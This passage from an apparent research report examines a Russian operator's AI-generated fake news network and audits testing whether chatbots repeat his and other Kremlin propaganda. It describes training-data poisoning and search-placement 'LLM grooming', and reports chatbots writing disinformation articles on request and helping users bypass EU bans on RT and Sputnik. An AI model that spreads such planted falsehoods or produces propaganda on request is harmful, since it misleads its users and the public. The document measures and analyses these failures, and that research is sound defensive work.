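The 21-point figure is a poor guide to what one of Dougan's articles could do, because he didn't control a chatbot's instructions and his readers couldn't argue with an article. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found conversations 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. Its figures imply a shift of about 7 points on a 100-point scale for the message and about 10 for the conversation.

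The low exposure in Velez and colleagues' experiment is more relevant to Dougan, who had to find readers without paying them. Many participants never encountered the argument, even though they were paid to hold at least ten conversations a week with the chatbot.

### From a survey to an ordinary reader

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, separate persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. They asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of a video's effect in a survey would remain if the video ran as a YouTube advertisement. The median answer was 14%, and answers ranged from 1% to 60%.

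If the 14% applied to Goldstein and colleagues' result, the 19-point effect of an article would shrink to about 2.7 points. If 10,000 people came across such an article and read it, about 270 more of them would agree with its claim than otherwise. This is only a rough illustration, since the experts were guessing about advertisements. People who choose to open an article may pay more attention to it than to an advertisement, but they may also be more likely to agree with it already.

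Evidence from the 2016 American election suggests that foreign propaganda often reaches people who already agree with it. For *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (2023), Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users and collected the posts that could have appeared in their feeds. One percent of the users accounted for 70% of the exposures to Russian accounts. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many exposures as Democrats or independents, so a campaign that favoured Donald Trump mostly reached his likely supporters.

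In the last month before the election, an average user could have seen about four posts a day from the Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or votes. They did not run an experiment, and a study of this size could miss a small effect. Still, the concentration they found is a good reason not to assume that millions of views of a Storm-1516 story mean millions of undecided voters saw it.

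### Does cheaper text mean more influence?

Chen and colleagues also tried to find people who would talk to a chatbot outside a survey. They spent about $200 on advertisements on Meta's platforms, which led to 55 conversations. Each conversation cost $3.68, including 5 cents for the language model, so a free model would have lowered the cost by just over 1%. Dougan faced much the same problem, because his articles probably cost only a few cents each to write and making them even cheaper would not help him find readers.

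Better writing would not help much if few people saw it. According to the essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely even tens of times as persuasive as average ones.

Easily produced text could still help Dougan by making an opinion look popular, which NewsGuard identified as one of his aims. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* (Dash, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,200 people, using false claims from two real campaigns about the 2020 American election and the COVID-19 pandemic. Some participants saw repeated posts with identical wording, and others saw versions reworded by ChatGPT.

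Participants who saw the reworded posts thought a larger share of the public accepted the campaign's story than a control group did. The reworded posts did not significantly increase belief in the claims across all participants, although an additional analysis suggested some effect among Republicans. Identical posts had no significant effect on perceived popularity, but the difference between identical and reworded posts wasn't significant either. These results give modest support to Dougan's strategy. The participants also saw the posts together, whereas a reader would have to come across several of his websites to get the same impression.

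Publishing more invented stories could also help, since a few of them get most of the views and each new one is another chance at a large audience. But to succeed, a story also needs a video and influencers to share it, and generating more text provides neither. A few dozen filler articles a day may be enough to make the website look genuine, and publishing ten times as many would probably add little.

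AI probably increases Dougan's influence on human readers by much less than it increases his output. It lets one person run many plausible-looking sites, and the articles seem to persuade about as well as the partisan news they replaced, but most of the extra articles compete for the same limited attention. Researchers could test this with records from Dougan's visitor counter, if those records survive and go back to September 2023. If visits to DCWeekly rose about 2.4-fold, as its output did, this conclusion would be wrong.

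## Tests of whether chatbots repeat the propaganda

Dougan wanted to influence chatbots as well as human readers. In January 2025 he told a conference of Russian officials in Moscow that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI" (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*). He probably said this at the event where he complained about the lack of good models for Russian news.

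Two of the leaked documents fit this aim: the undated plan for search visibility and the request for Russian news archives, which Dougan may never have sent. Wannenmacher stresses that nothing published from the files proves that Dougan changed any well-known chatbot.

### Training a model or placing pages

A chatbot answers from what its model learned in training and, if it can search the web, from pages it finds after the user asks a question. A propagandist can try to influence either source.

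The news archives would only have helped Dougan with a model of his own, because fine-tuning changes only the copy being trained. Fine-tuning might have given him a model that wrote better pro-Russian articles, or a pro-Russian chatbot for the public, but ChatGPT and Claude would not have changed. To influence other companies' models through training, he would have to publish text on the open web and hope that the companies collected it.

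The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, calls this LLM grooming. Other researchers also use the term for publishing pages that chatbots will find when they search. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) offers some evidence that propaganda could reach models through their training data. The lab found articles from the Pravda network in Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers use to train models. But developers filter the archive before using it, and the 3.6 million articles that the network published in 2024 would make up less than 0.2% of a monthly crawl, which usually contains more than two billion pages. The articles could still affect what a model says about an invented event that nobody else has written about.

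Placing pages where a chatbot can find them through search is much faster than getting them into its training data, because a page can appear in an answer as soon as a search engine has indexed it. It is also easier to undo, since the chatbot's developer can block the site without retraining the model. Dougan's plan for search visibility suits this method, whether or not he wrote it with chatbots in mind.

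Chatbots are most likely to repeat the propaganda where there is a data void, a subject on which few reliable pages exist. If someone asks about a witness Dougan invented, the answer may be based on Dougan's article, because no newspaper had any reason to write about that witness. An answer about Zelensky's career will be based on thousands of good sources.

### The Social Design Agency's plans

Another Russian operator had the same idea as Dougan. In June 2026, Bloomberg reported on 73 files leaked from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company under American, British and EU sanctions for spreading Kremlin disinformation. *Russia's Wiki Warfare Tries to Distort Reality, Documents Show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes plans for Wikipedia-style reference sites, news outlets and fake think tanks meant to influence search results and chatbot answers.

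One proposal, dated 14 April 2026, was to make a copy of Wikipedia for Armenia and put Russia-friendly passages in the most-read pages. Armenia was due to vote on 7 June. Bloomberg found three such sites, which were created in January and which their hosting company had recently suspended. Nikol Pashinyan, the prime minister whom the Russian campaign attacked, won decisively.

According to a January planning document, a German project was larger and had already created 200,000 web pages. Each month, its operators were supposed to edit 100 articles for search engines and use them to "train" six AI platforms. The document did not name the websites. An outsider can't retrain a company's model on demand, so "train" probably means getting chatbots to find the articles or repeat them.

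The agency's approach may work better on chatbots than Dougan's, because a reference page about a politician can stay relevant for years, whereas a rewritten news report is soon out of date.

These files are good evidence of what the agency wanted to achieve, but not that it succeeded. Euromaidan Press' *Russia is manipulating global AI chatbot ecosystems with fabricated websites* notes that the agency had targets for traffic and engagement, which gave its staff a reason to promise impressive numbers. Dougan's boast to the officials deserves similar caution.

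### NewsGuard's audits of 2024 and 2025

The only large test built on Dougan's own stories is from June 2024. Sadeghi (2024), in *Top 10 Generative AI Models Mimic Russian Disinformation Claims*, asked ten chatbots about 19 false stories from Dougan's network. For each story, every chatbot got a neutral question about whether the story was true, a prompt that assumed it was, and an open request for disinformation.

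Of the 570 answers, 181 (32%) repeated the false story, 152 of them as fact and 29 with a warning. In 245 answers the chatbot corrected the story, and in 144 it gave no real answer.

The 32% figure combines cases where a chatbot misleads its user by treating a fake newspaper as real with cases where it writes a false article for a user who already knows the story is false. A third of the prompts were requests for such articles, and NewsGuard did not publish separate results for them. When it asked for a news article about an invented Ukrainian whistleblower, eight of the ten chatbots wrote one.

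Some chatbots repeated false stories from the fake newspapers. NewsGuard asked about "Greg Robertson", an invented Secret Service agent who had supposedly found a wiretap at Donald Trump's Florida home. Several chatbots confirmed the story and cited the Flagstaff Post and Houston Post, both part of Dougan's network. One described another of his sites, ChicagoChron, as having "a reputation for accuracy". But nearly all the chatbots rejected the story about Zelensky's two yachts and cited fact-checks. Journalists had thoroughly debunked the yacht story because it was so famous, so there was no data void.

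In March 2025, Sadeghi and Blachez ran a similar audit using claims from the Pravda network. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* describes the network as a group of 150 sites that targeted 49 countries and had spread at least 207 false claims since April 2022. Ten chatbots repeated the network's claims 33% of the time. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* reports that the chatbots identified the claims as disinformation in 48% of answers and that 18% were inconclusive.

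Chatbots also repeat false claims that have nothing to do with the Pravda network, so NewsGuard went too far in concluding that the audit validated Dougan's promise to change AI. In NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), 11 chatbots repeated false claims about the news in general more than 28% of the time. The models and dates differ, so this rate isn't strictly comparable to the audit's, but the two are close enough that the network may have added little.

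Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, criticise the March audit for not publishing its full set of prompts and for counting some answers as repetition even though the chatbot had flagged the claim as disinformation. In their own test in April 2025, they asked four chatbots the same 13 questions, four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (about 5%) supported the false claim. Thirty-four (8%) cited a Pravda site, but only four of those used the site to support a false claim.

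Five of the 13 questions came from NewsGuard's audit. They produced 160 answers, so even if all 21 bad answers were among them, the rate would be only 13%. The obscurity of NewsGuard's questions therefore can't fully explain its 33% rate. The rest of the gap presumably comes from how the researchers scored the answers and which chatbots they tested.

Nearly all the citations came in answers to questions about very specific claims that reliable media had not covered. Alyukov and colleagues take this as evidence for data voids and against grooming. The evidence for data voids is good, but both explanations can be true. An operator who invents an event creates a subject that no reliable page covers, and then fills the gap with his own pages. Alyukov and colleagues themselves mention that someone can create a void artificially.

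### What the 2026 tests found

Chatbots have changed a great deal since those audits. Claude, for example, could not search the web until March 2025. Five tests from 2026 give a better idea of how current chatbots behave.

**NewsGuard on Claude.** For *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem*, Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez (2026) tested the free version of Claude in late April, asking two ordinary questions about each of ten pro-Kremlin falsehoods. Claude repeated the falsehood in three of 20 answers, citing Russian state-affiliated media each time. It also repeated the falsehood in two of ten answers to prompts that openly sought disinformation.

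One false claim was that 450 Ukrainians a month die crossing the river Tisza to escape the draft. Claude confirmed it and cited a Pravda site and an article from RT. The RT article was two years old and reported 45 deaths in total, which was accurate when it came out.

NewsGuard calls this a sharp increase because Claude had cited Russian state-affiliated sources 4% of the time in seven earlier audits. With 20 answers, each bad one changes the rate by five percentage points. If the true rate were still 4%, about one in 23 such tests would produce three or more bad answers by chance. Claude also tends to get both questions about the same claim wrong together, which makes a chance result somewhat more likely. The increase may be real, but confirming it would take a larger test.

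Publicity about the Pravda network may have contributed. Marc Faddoul, who directs the research group AI Forensics, told NewsGuard that links in articles exposing the network could push its sites higher in search results, because search engines treat links as a sign of importance.

**NPR and NewsGuard.** In July, the American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard to test six chatbots. The test, reported in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, used a neutral and a leading question about each of 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. NPR did not count an answer as a debunk if it affirmed a story and added a caution further down. Meta AI, for example, accepted the false claim that the French magazine *Le Point* had reported on thousands of Ukrainian soldiers staying in France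 illegally, and expressed doubts only in the sixth paragraph of its answer.

NPR also put the questions to four search engines, which the other audits did not do. It counted a search as a failure if every relevant link on the first page repeated the false story uncritically. The comparable failure for a chatbot was an answer that did not challenge the story at all. By these measures, chatbots failed less often than search engines, and they cited state-aligned media at about the same rate. The AI summaries above search results did worse than either, though Google's summaries debunked most stories and Bing's failed to debunk most. A person who switches from ordinary search to a chatbot therefore probably becomes less likely to be misled by these stories.

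Google objected that questions like these are rare in normal use. That is a fair reason not to treat the results as an overall error rate, but it doesn't affect the comparison with search engines, because NPR gave both the same questions.

Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, asked chatbots in June and August to retrieve material from RT and Sputnik, which the EU has banned. According to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026), those three chatbots summarised the articles and supplied links and quotations, often without mentioning the sanctions. Google's Gemini and the French chatbot Vibe resisted at first but complied after repeated requests, and only Meta AI refused.

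This is good evidence that the chatbots can help users get around the EU's ban, but not that they mislead anyone, since a person who asks for today's Sputnik articles knows the source. This evidence also has little bearing on Dougan's disguised sites.

The highest rates of repetition come from *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs*, published in October 2026 by the Global Disinformation Index, which assesses the disinformation risk of news sites. The organisation chose topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media barely cover. It counted 128 answers on contested or false claims from each of two models. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the claim in 70% of its answers and Mistral Large in 71%.

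"Repeated" here includes answers that warned the user. For instance, GDI asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. Claude reported the Russian defence ministry's claim but added that every report it had found came from Russian state media and that it could not find independent confirmation. When GDI asked Mistral the same question eight times, the answers ranged from a plain yes to a statement that there was no evidence for the claim.

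Claude presented a claim as true in 28% of the answers in which it repeated one, or about 20% of all its answers. For Mistral, the figures were 48% and about 34%.

The largest test had much more reassuring results. Greene and Shapiro published the study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in December and summarise it in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026). They built a system that writes questions from Kremlin propaganda and from news reports about Ukraine, put 6,000 questions to five models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10% of the answers agreed with Kremlin narratives, even when the questions came from the propaganda itself. The rate was lower still for ordinary questions about Ukraine. When the models presented the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time.

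### Why the results range from under 10% to 71%

| Test | Subject of the questions | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marchl and colleagues | 10 pro-Kremlin false claims | 20 from Claude | 15% repeated the claim as true |
| NPR | 15 false stories from three countries | 180 from six chatbots | About 25% were not full debunks |
| GDI | Claims that mainstream media barely covered | 128 each from two models | 70% and 71% repeated the claim; about 20% and 34% presented it as true |
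| Greene and Shapiro | Kremlin propaganda and Ukraine news | Nearly 90,000 from five models | Under 10% agreed with Kremlin narratives |

Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers counted. GDI's figure for Claude is 70% and NewsGuard's is 15%, but NewsGuard counted only answers that presented the claim as true. By that standard GDI's figure falls to about 20%, and the remaining difference is well within the uncertainty of a test with 20 answers.

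Both ways of counting are defensible. A warning makes an answer much less misleading, and an honest answer about Volnoye has to mention Russia's claim to reject it. But users may never read a warning that comes several paragraphs down. GDI's separate figures for claims that chatbots presented as true, flagged or left without comment are therefore more useful than its headline.

How often a chatbot cites propaganda sites is a different measure from how often it supports false claims. In Alyukov and colleagues' test, nearly all the citations of Pravda sites came from Microsoft's Copilot, but Google's Gemini supported false claims most often, in 13.5% of its answers. Greene and Shapiro also found that the best model depended on the measure. Gemini did not cite Kremlin sites, Claude almost always corrected the Kremlin's view, and ChatGPT rarely agreed with it. Counting citations can also miss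 sources that a chatbot used. GDI found that Claude sometimes searched the web without citing anything, so GDI's researchers had to look for the sources in the text of the answers.

The choice of questions explains most of the remaining difference. GDI looked for data voids, so its results describe the situations in which a chatbot is most likely to fail. Greene and Shapiro sampled propaganda much more widely, including narratives that journalists have answered many times. A model could repeat propaganda in every answer about an invented village battle and still have a low average rate across 6,000 questions. A working paper that Morgan Wack described to NPR supports this explanation. Wack found that AI tools give more inaccurate answers when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

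The number of questions also matters, and can be much smaller than the number of answers. Alyukov and colleagues' 416 answers came from only 13 questions. If GDI asked every question eight times, as it did with Volnoye, its 128 answers per model came from 16 questions. Repeating a question measures how consistently a chatbot answers it, but can't make up for an unusual choice of topics. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, criticise earlier audits for this and for not explaining how they wrote their questions.

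For someone asking about the war in Ukraine, Greene and Shapiro's result is the best guide, because they used far more questions and did not pick them by hand. GDI's result is a better guide for someone who has just seen a strange claim on social media and wants to check it. These are probably the people Dougan's stories reach, and a chatbot may find only his version of what they ask about. Nobody outside the AI companies knows how common these questions are. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that the companies should publish summary figures on what people ask, which would help settle how much the failures matter.

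### Did Dougan's own sites change any answers?

No published test isolates the effect of Dougan's sites. NewsGuard's June 2024 audit comes closest. Chatbots in that audit cited his sites as sources for his stories, so at least some answers probably depended on those pages. But his campaign had also spread the stories through YouTube videos and dozens of pro-Kremlin sites, so a chatbot might have found the same claims without his sites. The audit is also more than two years old, and none of the 2026 tests gives separate results for his network.

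To measure how Dougan's sites affect a chatbot's answers, researchers would have to ask it the same questions with those sites in its search results and with them removed. GDI ran a similar test on Claude, with and without a list of 191 sites known for spreading hostile propaganda. Without the list, those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers. With it, they appeared for only one. Claude agreed with the false claim about as often in both conditions, in 10 answers in one and 13 in the other.

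GDI considers such lists a partial solution, but this result gives them little support, though 34 pairs of answers are too few to rule out a moderate benefit. The claims may have reached Claude through other sites that repeated them. If the same happened with claims from Dougan's sites, blocking all his sites would mainly help against stories that had not spread elsewhere.

The leak makes a better test possible because Dougan's program lists the sites it served. Researchers could compare chatbots' answers with and without access to those sites. They should ask about ordinary news as well as his invented stories, since most of his output was slanted rewrites of real events. Most of these audits look for false claims, so they would miss a chatbot that got every fact right but repeated his slant. Greene and Shapiro's check for Kremlin views presented without correction could detect some of that.

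A similar comparison for training would be much harder, because only the developers know exactly which pages their models learned from. An outside group could train two small models, one with Dougan's articles and one without, and ask both the same questions. This would show whether his articles can change a model's answers, though a small model might not learn in the same way as Claude or ChatGPT.
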